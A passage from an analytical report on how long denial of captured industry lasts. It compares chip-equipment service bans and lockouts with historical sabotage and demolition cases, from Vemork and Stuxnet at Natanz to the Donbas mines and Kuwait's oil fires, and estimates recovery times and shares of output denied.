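The most important difference was probably that YMTC already had a working factory. An equipment maker's engineers are most needed while a fab is being set up, when they install each machine and adjust it until the whole sequence of steps yields usable chips. Jinhua lost them at that stage, along with the partner that was supplying the manufacturing process. YMTC's staff had run their machines for years and knew what normal production looked like. They already knew how to make the product, though they still had to repair the machines and find parts.

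YMTC also had more warning. Jinhua's collapse had shown Chinese chipmakers what an American listing could do, and YMTC had four years after it to stockpile parts and look for other suppliers. Chinese equipment makers improved during that time. Two cases are too few to show how much each of these advantages contributed to YMTC's survival. The withdrawal may still have harmed the company, since a fab can stay open while its yields fall and its expansion is delayed.

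Like YMTC, a captured fab in Taiwan would have a production line that already worked. But if its engineers had fled or refused to cooperate, it would be more like Jinhua, because nobody in the building would have run that line before. The captor's prospects would therefore depend heavily on how many of the staff it could keep.

### The proposed ban on servicing

American politicians are now considering service denial on a much larger scale. In April 2026 a bill in Washington proposed requiring allied countries to follow American export controls on chipmaking and named ASML's equipment, IO+ reported. The proposals have since expanded to include a ban on servicing DUV machines already in China. Chinese customers provided roughly a third of ASML's revenue in 2025, mostly by buying DUV systems, so the ban would affect many working machines.

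The case for a ban on servicing is that China would lose capacity it already has, whereas a ban on sales only limits growth. If China's DUV machines became less accurate or spent more time idle, the damage would extend well beyond its most advanced products.

In *Lithografie im Chipkrieg*, Schilling raises the possibility that a service ban could instead help China. If Chinese chipmakers that now call ASML had to turn to domestic firms for repairs and replacement parts, those firms would gain paying customers and a great deal of practice on ASML's machines. Many chipmakers prefer the original manufacturer's service while they can get it, because a bad repair can mean lost production. If a ban made that service unavailable, they would have less reason to avoid domestic suppliers.

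The disagreement is about whether the machines would degrade faster than Chinese engineers learned to maintain them. YMTC's experience suggests the engineers could keep up, though it involved many kinds of equipment and doesn't settle the matter for lithography. The long life of ASML's older DUV systems also supports this view. But a machine that lasts for decades can still need original parts to work at the accuracy a modern chip requires. A long public debate also weakens the ban, since Chinese chipmakers have had months to buy spare parts, which Jinhua didn't have time to do.

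A service ban is also difficult to use twice. Chinese chipmakers depend on ASML's engineers, so Western governments can withdraw that support in a crisis, when its sudden loss would do the most harm. If they withdraw it in peacetime, they may slow China's chip industry for some years, but its chipmakers will have learned to manage without ASML by the time a war begins.

### The reported EUV prototype

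China is also trying to replace the machines themselves. Some people have likened the work behind the EUV prototype reported in December 2025 to the Manhattan Project, according to IO+. If the report is right, China got as far as a prototype despite a ban on EUV exports that had held for years.

Gilli and colleagues have doubts about reverse engineering largely because the machine is so finely balanced. An EUV system has to keep thousands of interdependent processes within limits that are often smaller than an atom, and a slight change in temperature, vibration, alignment or contamination can spoil the chips. Someone who had the machine would still lack ASML's relationships with suppliers and what it learned from failed attempts to control these processes.

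This argument is strongest against copying. Someone who captures a working EUV machine only has to keep it running, which is a smaller task than building one. That is still hard, because a captor with no one to make replacement mirrors would eventually need to copy parts of the machine.

The prototype is also weak evidence of how much can be learned from a machine alone, because the project had former ASML engineers, who brought some of the experience that Gilli and colleagues say can't be learned from the hardware. The engineers' involvement suggests that a government trying to deny someone this industry should worry at least as much about who hires the engineers as about where the machines are. Until China can build production machines of its own, captured EUV machines would be hard to replace.

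### How long the denial lasted

Only the Polish case gives a reasonably firm time for breaking a lock. In the others, the time is often unknown or known only to within a limit.

| Case | What the holder had | How long denial held |
|---|---|---|
| Melitopol farm machines | The machines and hired consultants | Unknown; thieves were still trying in spring 2022 |
| Newag trains | The trains, manuals, a few spare computers and hired specialists | About two months of analysis; one train kept its lock |
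| DMG MORI's Russian plant | An intact plant and state backing | About two years at most, including the time before seizure |
| Fujian Jinhua | A new fab with no established production | Production stalled, with no quick recovery |
| YMTC | A working fab and experienced staff | Production continued |

Skilled engineers with uninterrupted physical access to a machine seem likely to break a software lock within months. Loss of know-how can hold a factory back for longer, as it did at Jinhua, because no single discovery restores it. These are only a few cases, and the trains may have been unusually easy to unlock because Dragon Sector could compare locked trains with working ones. If ASML shut down every EUV machine in Taiwan at once, a captor would have no working machine for comparison, and a mistake while trying to unlock one could damage a machine that nobody would replace. ASML's lock may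 also be much stronger than those in the trains.

Published cases probably make workarounds look easier than they are, because failures rarely make the news. Dragon Sector presented its success at a conference, but if SPS had not found outside help after its own staff failed, the trains would have been recorded as broken for unknown reasons. Thieves and arms factories have reason to hide their successes, so some locks may have been bypassed without anyone hearing of it, but failures are even less likely to be reported.

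Even a two-month lockout would substantially delay a fab. If the wafers in progress had spoiled by the time a captor unlocked the machines, the first new chips could take up to six more months to finish. The captor might therefore wait eight months for them, even if every machine worked properly as soon as it was unlocked.

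## Sabotage of working plants and how long repairs took

Whoever holds a broken machine can't restart it with code and needs replacement parts, people who can fit them, and time. Historians, inspectors and companies have recorded how long repairs took at a handful of working plants that saboteurs or hackers attacked. The best figures come from an Iranian uranium plant that international inspectors visited regularly. The wartime figures are rougher, but they include two cases in which attackers returned to hit the repaired equipment.

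### The heavy-water plant at Vemork

German physicists in the Second World War wanted heavy water, which contains a heavier form of hydrogen, to slow neutrons in a reactor. When the war began, the only factory making it in industrial quantities was Norsk Hydro's at Vemork in Norway, which had cheap hydroelectric power. On 28 February 1943, during the German occupation, nine Norwegian soldiers working with the Allies blew up the equipment in the factory's cellar that concentrated the heavy water.

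*The Race for Norwegian Heavy Water, 1940-1945* (Njølstad, Grimnes and colleagues, 1995) reports that the plant was out of action for one and a half to two months, but that production stopped for five. Norsk Hydro's *The Heroes of Telemark* likewise reports that production restarted within six months. Production probably took longer to resume than the repairs took because the plant enriched water in stages, each starting from the product of the one before. The repaired equipment, like a restarted fab, had to run for some time before the last stage yielded anything.

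*An Early History of Heavy Water* (Waltham, 1998) reports that the Germans also lost 500 kilograms of heavy water in the explosion, and that they had raised output to about a tonne a year. At that rate, they would have made a little over 400 kilograms during the five months without production, slightly less than they lost from the cellar.

American bombers attacked Vemork in November 1943. Accounts of the damage conflict. According to Norsk Hydro's history, the bombs totally destroyed the power station and the electrolysis plant, but Waltham describes minimal damage to the electrolysis building, and Grimnes writes that the bombs hardly touched the concentration plant in the cellar. All three agree that the Germans then gave up making heavy water there, which Waltham attributes mainly to fear that further raids would endanger explosives production at the same site. If Grimnes and Waltham are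 right about the damage, the bombing ended production while leaving the essential equipment largely intact, because the Germans no longer thought the plant worth defending. Soldiers had destroyed that equipment in the earlier sabotage, but the Germans repaired the plant and production resumed after five months.

In February 1944, saboteurs sank the ferry that was carrying the remaining heavy water towards Germany. The bombing and the sinking together killed 35 Norwegians and four German soldiers.

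Jomar Brun, who had run hydrogen research at Norsk Hydro, calculated that the Germans received 2.5 tonnes of heavy water from Vemork, about half of what they could have had without the attacks. Their physicists thought a reactor needed four to five tonnes. By those figures, the attacks may have kept them from filling even one reactor. Grimnes nevertheless judges that the attacks had a modest effect on the German nuclear programme. The Germans had given up on a bomb by the autumn of 1942, before the first Allied attempt on the plant. Their reactor work had a low priority, and Allied bombing disrupted the laboratories in Germany.

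### Sabotage by agreement at Sochaux

In July 1943, British bombers attacked Peugeot's factory at Sochaux in eastern France, which made vehicles and parts for the German forces. The historian Patrick Howarth, quoted by Spartacus Educational, wrote that no bomb fell within a kilometre of the factory but that the raid killed French civilians. Harry Rée, an agent of Britain's Special Operations Executive (SOE), which organised sabotage in occupied countries, then told one of Peugeot's directors that the company could either let saboteurs wreck its vital machinery or wait for the bombers to return. According to a summary of a book by O'Connor on the bookseller iMusic's site, Rée also promised Allied compensation after the war.

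Peugeot's staff may not have needed much persuading. In the SOE account in WW2 Today's *SOE in France 1941-1945*, they were already considering sabotaging their own factory to prevent another raid, and the chief electrician showed the agent round the machinery. Unlike bomber crews, the saboteurs had advice from people who knew which machines would be hardest to replace.

Popular accounts usually say that the first explosions, on 5 November 1943, stopped work for German tanks for three months. In February 1944 saboteurs blew up the replacement equipment, and they also destroyed the machines that the Germans had brought in to resume work on aircraft engines. Because of these repeated attacks, the three months do not measure how long the factory needed to recover.

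It is much harder to say how much the sabotage hurt Germany. Volkswagen took over the technical direction of Peugeot in March 1943 and drew up a list of urgent work. Lessmann (1990), in *Industriebeziehungen zwischen Deutschland und Frankreich während der deutschen Besatzung 1940-1944*, found that Peugeot had completed none of it to any significant extent by July 1944. But in August 1943, almost three months before the first explosion, the regional German armaments office was already worried that much of the time since the takeover talks had been wasted. Truck production in France as a whole fell by about half between 1942 and 1943. Delay, bombing and shortages would probably have kept Sochaux's output low even without the sabotage.

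Peugeot lost far more equipment at the end of the occupation, when the works were emptied. Company engineers searched western Europe for the looted machines and recovered about 70% of them, according to L'Aventure Association's *The Miracle of the Sochalienne Renaissance*.

### A thousand centrifuges at Natanz

Iran's plant at Natanz enriches uranium in centrifuges, fast-spinning machines linked in groups of 164. Lightly enriched uranium can fuel power stations, and further enrichment makes it usable in weapons. In late 2009 or early 2010, Iran replaced about 1,000 of the centrifuges. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1,000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?* (Albright, Brannan and Walrond, 2010) treats the replacement as a sign that they had broken. The likely cause was Stuxnet, a malicious program written to damage industrial equipment and hide its presence from the operators.

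Their figures come from the quarterly reports of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors counted the machines. The plant lost more than a tenth of its peak of 8,692 centrifuges. In the worst-affected section, the inspectors found 11 of 18 groups disconnected, so perhaps a fifth of the plant's machines were out of use for a time. Yet the plant's output of enriched uranium rose significantly over the same three months and stayed at the higher level. *What Cyber Attack?* (Jones, 2011) also found a steady production rate in the inspectors' figures from a year later.

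Iran had designed the plant so that broken centrifuges could be replaced quickly. The centrifuges were an unreliable model, and officials close to the IAEA told Albright and his co-authors that up to 10% could fail in a year. At the plant's peak size, a 10% failure rate would have meant replacing about 870 machines a year in normal operation. Stuxnet therefore caused little more than one bad year's breakages, though within a few months.

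Iran also had far more centrifuges than it was using. The inspectors' counts for February 2010 imply that only 23 groups, or about 3,800 machines, were enriching uranium, fewer than half the number installed at the peak. The operators could lose a thousand machines and still feed uranium into the groups that worked best. Hundreds of new centrifuges then arrived to replace the broken ones despite international sanctions, according to a Washington Post report summarised by Daily Alert.

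In February 2011 Albright and his co-authors estimated that Iran might have materials for only 12,000 to 15,000 centrifuges in total, Iran Times reported. Iran had already deployed 9,000 and lost about 1,000 in routine operation and another 1,000 to Stuxnet, which left materials for between 1,000 and 4,000 more. The Stuxnet losses barely affected output, but a few more attacks on the same scale could have used up the remaining materials. Iran could not then have replaced centrifuges that broke, and the plant would have shrunk.

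Rising output also doesn't prove that the attack had no effect, because the plant produced much less than its centrifuges' design allowed and might have grown faster without the damage. The February 2011 analysis, which Dawn reported, concluded that Stuxnet had slowed the nuclear programme without stopping Iran from adding to its stockpile. Albright, Stricker and Walrond (2010) suggested in *IAEA Iran Safeguards Report* that Stuxnet might also have caused an unexplained halt in enrichment in late 2010. Their employer, the Institute for Science and International Security (2011), reported that by October 2011 the plant was getting about as much enriched uranium from each unit of feed as it had just before the attack.

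Some doubt remains about the cause. Albright and his co-authors could not confirm that Natanz used the equipment that Stuxnet targeted, and they considered a manufacturing fault possible. However, President Ahmadinejad admitted that hostile software had caused problems in a limited number of centrifuges.

### When the power fails

Natanz later suffered two sudden power losses. After the blackout of April 2021, Albright told the journalist Kim Zetter that engineers can restore power quickly even when electrical equipment is damaged. But if the backup supply fails at the same time as the main one, some centrifuges break, because they have to slow down in a controlled way. He suspected that this had happened, according to Zetter's *Sabotage at Iranian Nuclear Plant Was Likely Meant to Permanently Damage Centrifuges*. Production could therefore remain disrupted after power returned, and outsiders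 could only estimate how many machines had broken.

The IAEA reported that an Israeli attack on 13 June 2025 destroyed the substation, main power supply building and backup generators at Iran's Natanz site. Three days later its director general, Rafael Grossi, told the agency's board that the loss of power might have damaged the centrifuges in the underground hall, although there was no indication of a direct hit on the hall. The BBC's *Centrifuges at Iran's Natanz site likely destroyed, nuclear watchdog says* soon reported his view that the centrifuges had probably not survived.

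Nobody can now separate the damage caused by the blackout from the damage caused by bombs, so the case is a poor test of what a power cut alone can do. The IAEA reported signs of direct impacts on the underground halls that same week, based on further satellite images. American aircraft then struck Natanz and two other nuclear sites, as the IAEA's *Update on Developments in Iran (5)* (2025) confirmed.

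At the end of June, Grossi said that Iran could resume enrichment in "a matter of months", according to *IAEA chief warns Iran may restart uranium enrichment soon* (2025). He was describing the capability of Iran's whole programme, not reporting repairs at Natanz. Iran could have resumed enrichment by running a few machines elsewhere.

### Stoppages with little physical damage

On 27 June 2022 Khouzestan Steel, one of Iran's biggest steelmakers, said a cyberattack had forced it to stop work until further notice (RFE/RL, *Iranian Steel Firm Halts Production After Cyberattack*, 2022). A group calling itself Predatory Sparrow claimed responsibility and released a video of a fire at the plant. The company's chief executive said there was no damage that would affect supplies to customers (Debre, *Cyberattack Forces Iran Steel Company to Halt Production*, Associated Press, 2022).

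Both sides had reasons to misstate the damage, and luck may have limited it more than either admitted. Awen Collective's *Predatory Sparrow Hacker Group claim Iranian Steel Cyber Attack* reports that company insiders told the news site IranWire that electricity restrictions had already idled the production lines. If so, the attack caused little damage because little was running, and much of the lost production would have been lost anyway. IranWire's *Hacking Group Predatory Sparrow Takes Down Steel Plants in Iran* calls the halt temporary, but the public accounts don't establish when normal production resumed.

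A 2018 computer virus outbreak at TSMC gives a much clearer figure for how long recovery takes when a plant's hardware is unharmed. The virus got in by accident and spread through the company's systems and fab tools in Taiwan on the evening of 3 August. TSMC (2018) announced that about 80% of the affected tools were working again by the afternoon of 5 August, and the company confirmed in its annual report that the rest were back by 6 August. It did not say what share of its tools the virus had reached.

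TSMC expected the outbreak to reduce that quarter's revenue by about 3%, or a little under three days of sales. It did not expect to make up the delayed shipments until the following quarter, so three days of machine downtime delayed some customers' chips by weeks or months.

The virus cost TSMC about NT$2.6 billion. Five months later, a batch of substandard photoresist, the light-sensitive chemical that coats the wafers, cost it about NT$3.4 billion, according to the company's 2019 report. The photoresist broke no machines. Unfinished wafers in a fab can be worth more than several days of machine time, much as the heavy water in Vemork's cellar was worth more than the months of lost production.

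TSMC recovered under nearly ideal conditions. Its own engineers were on site, they wanted the machines to work, and they could call the manufacturers for help. A captor would lack some or all of these advantages, so three days is close to the shortest recovery one could expect.

### Whether a few precise blows can stop an industry

The best evidence that a few well-chosen attacks can stop an industry comes from Vemork, where a few halved the supply of an important material, heavy water. But Vemork was an unusual target because it was the only plant of its kind and had no large stock of heavy water elsewhere to draw on during repairs.

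Germany's dependence on the plant was also partly a mistake. Graphite can do the same job as heavy water in a reactor, and the Americans used it in theirs. Waltham explains that German physicists had tested graphite that was not pure enough, and that the army refused to pay for further purification. If they had obtained pure enough graphite, the attacks on Vemork would have mattered much less. Saboteurs usually can't make sure that their enemy has no other way to get the same result.

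Natanz was closer to an ordinary large factory, because it had many identical machines working side by side. A plant with 100 such machines that needs only 60 can lose 40 without producing any less. Even a plant with no idle machines loses only a share of its output when some machines break, and its engineers can use parts from the broken machines to keep the others running. Spare capacity protects a plant immediately, stored parts help until they run out, and a stock of finished goods keeps customers supplied during repairs.

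Like Natanz, a large fab runs several machines of most kinds and keeps spare parts. Iran made its own centrifuges, so it could replace broken ones until it ran out of materials. A captor in Taiwan would have only the EUV parts it found in the building, so modest damage might reduce production only slightly at first, but each later breakdown would reduce it more.

At Sochaux and Vemork, the attackers could wait for repairs and strike again because some local people were willing to help them. Staff who sabotage a plant just before they lose it may get only one attempt. The first attack on Vemork, which stopped production for five months, is therefore a better comparison for them than the whole campaign, which ended production.

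### How representative the cases are

Most sabotage leaves no detailed record. Sabotage acts in France rose from an average of 60 a month in 1942 to 1,080 a month in early 1944, according to the French government's history site Chemins de mémoire. Sochaux is famous partly because its story is neat. O'Connor's book describes a committee that went on to target more than thirty French factories with the same kind of blackmail, but these cases are much less well known. Forty-one British soldiers and airmen died in the first attempt on Vemork, in November 1942, without reaching the plant. That attempt would probably be forgotten if the second had not succeeded.

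Attacks that worked are therefore over-represented, just as successful workarounds are in accounts of locked machines. The bias in recovery times is harder to judge. Governments and companies like to announce quick repairs, so slow ones may go unreported. Some successful sabotage may also be mistaken for ordinary breakdowns, especially at a plant like Natanz, where machines often fail. In nearly every case, the people doing the repairs could draw on a working economy and had strong reasons to hurry.

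The table gives the best available figures. Where more attacks or other damage followed, the recovery time reflects these as well as the first attack.

| Case | Share of capacity lost | Recovery time | What limited the repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vemork, February 1943 | All heavy-water production | Equipment 1.5–2 months; production about 5 months | Rebuilding the only such plant, then probably enriching water through every stage again |
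| Sochaux, November 1943 | Work for German tanks; share of the whole factory unknown | About 3 months, by popular accounts | Replacing special machinery, which saboteurs then destroyed |
| Natanz, Stuxnet, 2009–10 | Over 10% of centrifuges; perhaps 20% disconnected | No fall in total output; the damaged section took months | Little at first, thanks to idle machines and spares; materials in the longer run |
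| Natanz, April 2021 | Unclear | Power quickly; centrifuges unclear | Replacing centrifuges broken by the sudden stop |
| Natanz, June 2025 | Probably most or all centrifuges | Unknown; Grossi forecast months for some enrichment in Iran | Power supply, broken centrifuges and later bombing |
| Khouzestan Steel, June 2022 | Production halted, though lines may already have been idle | Unknown; described as temporary | Unclear |
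| TSMC, August 2018 | Undisclosed share of tools | 3 days for the tools; shipments into the next quarter | Cleaning infected systems; time needed to finish wafers |

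## Wartime demolitions and what the occupier got running again

A government retreating from a whole region can destroy or remove nearly everything in it, while a saboteur usually reaches only a few machines in one plant. The invader then has to find the engineers, electricity and parts to restart production. Germany had Romanian oil flowing again within months of a demolition in 1916, and Japan restored most of the Dutch East Indies' oil output in its second year there. But in the coal mines of the Donbas, in eastern Ukraine, German engineers worked for 22 months and restored only a few per cent of output. The comparison is rough because the regions also differed in many other ways, but the gap is too large to be explained by errors in the records.

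### Romania, 1916

Before 1914, Germany bought most of Romania's oil, according to the encyclopedia 1914-1918-online. When Romania joined the Allies in 1916 and German armies invaded, Britain asked the Romanian government to destroy its oil industry and sent Colonel John Norton-Griffiths, an engineering contractor, to see that it happened.

GEO ExPro's *The Winning of Romanian Oil* and Europe Centenary both report 70 destroyed refineries. GEO ExPro reports more than 1,500 plugged wells, but Europe Centenary counts only 400 wells, perhaps because it leaves out those that the demolition teams blocked without burning. GEO ExPro quotes the German general Erich Ludendorff, who called the destruction "very thorough".

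German engineers resumed work in the spring of 1917 at about a quarter of capacity. Output that year was 3.7 million barrels, according to *Romanian oil industry 1911 1916* (2012), compared with about 13.6 million in 1913 in the usual industry statistics. Those statistics put 1918 output at about 8.7 million barrels, but Romania later claimed, when seeking compensation, that it was less than half the prewar level. The demolition therefore deprived Germany of nearly three quarters of normal output in the first year and perhaps a third to a half in the second.

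The loss in 1917 was about 1.4 million tonnes of oil. Austria-Hungary, the other main producer on Germany's side, pumped only 900,000 tonnes that year. Norton-Griffiths's work therefore hurt Germany, even though the damage didn't last.

The Germans restored oil production quickly partly because the demolitions had left the oil underground intact. Engineers who can't clear a blocked well can drill another beside it if they know where to drill. The occupiers had help from geologists and engineers who knew the fields. They came from Steaua Romana, a Romanian company that Deutsche Bank had controlled before the war.

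Romanian oil production recovered more slowly in peacetime. According to GEO ExPro, it took another six years to regain its prewar level after the Germans withdrew and repairs were made, because demand was weak. The occupying army had a stronger reason to hurry because it was short of fuel. Peacetime recovery times can therefore make a demolition look more effective than it would be against a desperate occupier.

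### The Dutch East Indies, 1942

Japan went to war in December 1941 largely to get the oil of the Dutch East Indies, now Indonesia. Dutch troops and oil company staff wrecked wells, tanks and refineries as the Japanese approached, but at Palembang on Sumatra, the site of the biggest refineries, Japanese paratroopers landed before the defenders had finished. Japan also sent much of its own small oil industry south, with crews and drilling equipment gathered for the purpose.

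Historians usually quote oil output figures from *Oil in Japan's War*, a report by the US Strategic Bombing Survey, the American government's postwar study of the air war. The report puts output at roughly 65 million barrels in 1940, 26 million in 1942 and 50 million in 1943. During the war, Allied experts guessed that Japan had secured only about 11 million barrels in 1942, but their forecast of 55 million for 1943 was close.

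The recovery was probably so fast in large part because the demolition was incomplete. In February 1943 Frank Knox, the US Navy Secretary, told reporters that the Japanese had restarted shallow wells in northern Borneo and were undoubtedly using installations in the Indies that had not been destroyed, according to *East Indies Oil*, a newspaper report of the time. Repairing refineries was harder than replacing wells, but Japan could ship crude oil home, where it had some spare refining capacity.

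That solution depended on tankers, and American submarines sank more and more of them. By 1944 Japan's main difficulty was getting the oil home. Demolition on land had delayed Japan's access to the Indies' oil by a year or so, and the Allies eventually cut it off at sea.

### The Donbas, 1941–43

Before the German invasion, about 314,000 miners in the Donbas dug 85 million tonnes of coal a year, more than 57% of the Soviet total, according to Penter's *Opfer zweier Diktaturen*. German troops occupied the western part in October 1941 and held it until early September 1943. They took the eastern part in the summer of 1942 and lost it in February 1943.

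*Bergbau und Eisenhüttenindustrie in der Ukraine unter deutscher Besatzung (1941-1944)* (Riedel, 1973) gives the fullest account of what the Germans found there. In November 1941 the German mining commissioner for the region reported that no mine could have run even with electricity. He thought restoring prewar output would take many years, even with help from every relevant industry in Europe. Restoring 10% of it, or at most 20%, seemed conceivable to him.

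Riedel's production figures show that the commissioner was roughly right. The last column compares these figures with the prewar average for the whole Donbas, about 7.1 million tonnes a month.

| Period | Coal mined (tonnes) | Share of the prewar rate |
|---|---|---|
| November 1941 to January 1942 | 9,000 in three months | Under 0.1% |
| April 1942 | 30,000 | 0.4% |
| October 1942 | 240,000 | 3.4% |
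| December 1942 | 392,000 | 5.5% |
| January 1943 | 450,000 | 6.4% |
| February 1943 | 182,000 | 2.6% |
| July 1943 | 455,600 | 6.4% |

In all, the Germans mined 4.07 million tonnes of coal. Over roughly the same period they had to send 17.48 million tonnes into occupied Soviet territory, more than three quarters of it for the railways. They had also found about 1.3 million tonnes already in heaps in the Donbas, almost a third as much as they later mined. The retreating Soviet troops had disabled the mines much more thoroughly than they had disposed of the stocks.

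Riedel relies partly on statements by German managers in defence of Paul Pleiger, the head of the company that ran the mines, at his Nuremberg trial. They had reason to stress how badly the Soviets had wrecked the region and how well the company treated its workers. The production totals are more trustworthy because they come from an internal report of October 1943.

#### Missing machines

The missing equipment surprised German engineers more than the damage did. In less than two months the Soviets had taken entire rolling mills out of Ukrainian steelworks, including single pieces weighing up to 100 tonnes. The steelworks at Krivoy Rog, west of the Donbas, had an estimated 2,000 electric motors in peacetime, and the Germans found about 50. Riedel concludes that missing machines usually delayed a restart much more than explosions did, because a plant with little visible damage could be useless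 without a few essential items.

The Germans replaced some of this equipment from elsewhere. They bought about 25 million Reichsmarks' worth of machinery for the Donbas mines by the end of 1942, dismantled four briquette factories in Germany to send east, and seized heavy engines from idle works in Belgium and France. All of it had to travel on railways that the army was already overloading, and the Germans could not supply everything the mines needed, even with half of Europe's factories to draw on.

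#### Power and water

Soviet planners had concentrated electricity generation in a few large stations, so the loss of one affected hundreds of mines. The most important station was the hydroelectric plant on the Dnieper at Zaporizhzhia. Retreating Soviet forces blew a gap of about 180 metres in its dam in August 1941. The flood killed people downstream, though historians still dispute how many. The Germans expected to finish repairing the dam in the spring of 1943 but finished that January, about 17 months after the explosion.

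Coal mines need electricity even when nobody is mining, to pump out the water that seeps in. In the first winter the mining commissioner could not keep his mines from flooding because the army needed what little power there was. At the end of 1942 the Donbas had only 5% of its former generating capacity, or about 36 megawatts. Pumping out the mines alone would have taken 30 megawatts, but the coal industry was getting three or four. By then 334 mines and small shafts had flooded. Much of this damage happened after the Soviets had left, and it grew worse every week the power stayed off.

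The shortage was also circular, because most of the surviving power stations burned coal. The Germans had captured one steelworks in Mariupol so quickly that it was still running. It needed more than 1,000 tonnes of coking coal a day to generate electricity for the region, but trains brought only about 500.

But a lack of electricity doesn't fully explain the low output. By July 1943 the repaired dam supplied all the power the mines needed, and the trains were running well. Output that month set a record for the occupation but was still only 6.4% of the prewar rate. If the western area the Germans then held had accounted for half of prewar output, they were getting about 13% of what those mines had produced before the war.

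#### Missing and starving workers

In the ironworks along the Dnieper, up to 80% of unskilled workers had stayed, but only about 30% of skilled workers and engineers. In the Donbas mines, everyone from foreman up had left. According to Penter's *Kohle für Hitler*, the Red Army had also taken nearly all the mine plans, so the Germans depended on a few local specialists who remembered the underground workings. Soviet tribunals later gave some of these locals long sentences as collaborators. The Germans also brought in about 1,800 specialists of their own, many from the Ruhr.

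The occupiers then made their labour shortage worse. German planners had intended to starve the industrial cities so that food could go to the army and to Germany. Workers were allotted 325 grams of bread a day, with nothing for their families, and often did not receive even that. In April 1942 the military economic authorities reported that some miners were almost too weak to work and came only when forced. According to Soviet figures, the Germans also deported more than 330,000 people from the Donbas to work in Germany.

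By December 1942 the mines had about 96,500 Soviet civilian workers, almost a third of the prewar workforce, but produced less than 6% of prewar output. Output per worker was about a fifth of the prewar level. Many workers were clearing rubble rather than cutting coal, and the rest were hungry and short of tools and power. More workers would have helped, but the number of workers was not the only constraint.

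Better food helped increase the workforce. In the summer of 1942 Hitler ordered better supplies for the miners, and the rations began to arrive. Penter reports that the workforce then grew to more than 100,000 by November, as miners returned to work. The capture of new mining districts and the use of prisoners of war also contributed. An occupier who had fed people from the start might have done considerably better, so the Donbas figures probably overstate what the Soviet demolition achieved by itself.

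#### A short occupation

The Germans lost the Donbas while they were still rebuilding it. Pleiger hoped for 30,000 tonnes of coal a day by mid-1943 and 60,000 by the end of the year. His company planned for more than 100,000 a day by the end of 1944. That would have been over 40% of the prewar rate, three years after the demolition.

The plan seems doubtful because the mines produced about 15,000 tonnes a day in July 1943, half of the mid-year target, even though the power shortage was over. But Pleiger had met his more modest target for 1942, and output in the west was still rising. A longer occupation would have reduced the share of output denied, but the mines seem unlikely to have recovered as fast as the oilfields of the Indies.

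Like the Soviet army before them, the Germans wrecked the mines when they left. A full evacuation of the large works would have taken at least three months, but the order came days before the Red Army arrived. Some plants had only hours' notice, and most of the factories in Taganrog survived because the troops left so quickly. (Albert Speer, the armaments minister, later resisted similar orders inside Germany.) The Soviets then began repairing the mines.

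By May 1945, 67 of the most important mines were fully working again and another 70 were producing, according to *Quick Restoration* (1945), a Reuters report from Moscow in the Evening Post. The Donbas was again producing more coal than any other Soviet basin. Moscow's wartime announcements warrant some caution, but these figures suggest that the Soviets restored the mines much faster than the Germans had. The Soviets had workers, engineers and mine plans that the Germans had lacked, although both used forced labour.

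#### An exception at Nikopol

The Germans did much better with manganese, a metal needed to make high-grade steel. Germany had almost none of its own and had been importing it from the Soviet Union. The mines at Nikopol, west of the Donbas, had produced about 100,000 tonnes of ore a month. The retreating Soviets burned the wooden towers and removed or damaged all the hoisting gear, pumps and fans.

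At the Nikopol manganese mines, Pleiger's engineers chose 14 of about 50 shafts and put nearly all their resources into them. They stripped tens of thousands of tonnes of machinery from the iron mines at Krivoy Rog and let the lower levels there flood to save electricity for Nikopol. The Nikopol mines were also shallow, which made them easier to reopen. By the spring of 1942 they were producing about a fifth of their former output, and by the end of the year they had yielded 642,000 tonnes, about half of a normal year's production. In the second half of 1942, manganese deliveries from the occupied east exceeded Germany's entire consumption.

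The Soviets had denied Germany most of the region's output but not the material it needed most. The Germans repaired Nikopol with parts from the iron mines at Krivoy Rog, so they might have had more trouble if the Soviets had wrecked Nikopol a little less thoroughly and the surviving machinery at Krivoy Rog a little more. Demolition at one site can fail if another site still has usable spare parts.

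### Maikop, 1942

Hitler told his generals in June 1942 that he would have to end the war if he did not get the oil of Maikop and Grozny, in the northern Caucasus. After seeing the demolitions in Ukraine, the German high command expanded its special oil unit to 10,794 men with 1,142 vehicles and six aircraft, ready to follow the combat troops into the oil fields (Hayward 2000, *Too Little, Too Late*).

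The Germans reached only Maikop, in mid-August, according to Military Review's *The truth about the captured Maykop oil*. They found it already wrecked. By most accounts they were getting only about 70 barrels a day from it by January 1943, shortly before they had to leave.

Hayward's figures imply that Maikop and Grozny together had produced about three million tonnes a year, or 60,000 barrels a day. Even if Maikop's share was only a third, the Germans recovered well under 1% of the field's earlier output.

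The Maikop demolition looks like the most successful of all, but the occupation lasted only about five months, and Romania's wells were also producing very little a few months after their destruction. With another year, the oil brigade might have restored a good part of Maikop's output, although it was working close to the front and far from its suppliers.

Transport may have been a bigger obstacle than demolition. German staff warned in a March 1941 report, quoted by Hayward, that only 10,000 tonnes of Caucasian oil a month could travel overland to Germany, even if the fields were intact. Oil could not go by sea while the Soviet fleet controlled the Black Sea. German troops in the region could have used some of the fuel, but most of Maikop's oil would probably have stayed in the Caucasus even without the demolitions.

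### Kuwait, 1991

In early 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to more than 600 of Kuwait's oil wells as an American-led coalition drove them out. Because the retreating occupier had done the damage, the repairs fell to the owners, who had money, open ports and access to the world's specialist firms. International teams put out the last fire in November 1991, about eight months after the war ended, although early forecasts had been that the fires would burn for years.

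Kuwait produced about 1.8 million barrels of oil a day in 1989. US government energy statistics show an average of about 0.2 million in 1991, 1.1 million in 1992 and 1.9 million in 1993. Although conditions for repair were very favorable, the country needed about two years to regain its old output.

Over those two years Kuwait lost a larger share of its production than Japan did in the Indies in 1942 and 1943, most likely because the Iraqis damaged most of Kuwait's wells, whereas the Dutch ran out of time. How thoroughly an oilfield is demolished may matter as much as the resources of whoever repairs it. Outside help made a visible difference in Kuwait mainly in the third year, when production had fully recovered.

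### The share of output denied

We can compare these cases by the share of output denied, which is the lost output divided by what an undamaged industry would have produced in the same period.

At 65 million barrels a year, the Indies would have produced 130 million barrels in 1942 and 1943. They actually produced about 76 million, so the Japanese went without 54 million barrels, or 42%. The Dutch surrendered only in March 1942, however. If we count expected output from then and assume Japan got all the oil produced in 1942, the expected output falls to 119 million barrels and the share denied to 36%.

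The occupation of the western Donbas lasted 22 months, from November 1941 to August 1943. At 85 million tonnes of coal a year, the whole basin would have produced about 156 million tonnes in that time. The Germans got 4.07 million, so they were denied 97% of it.

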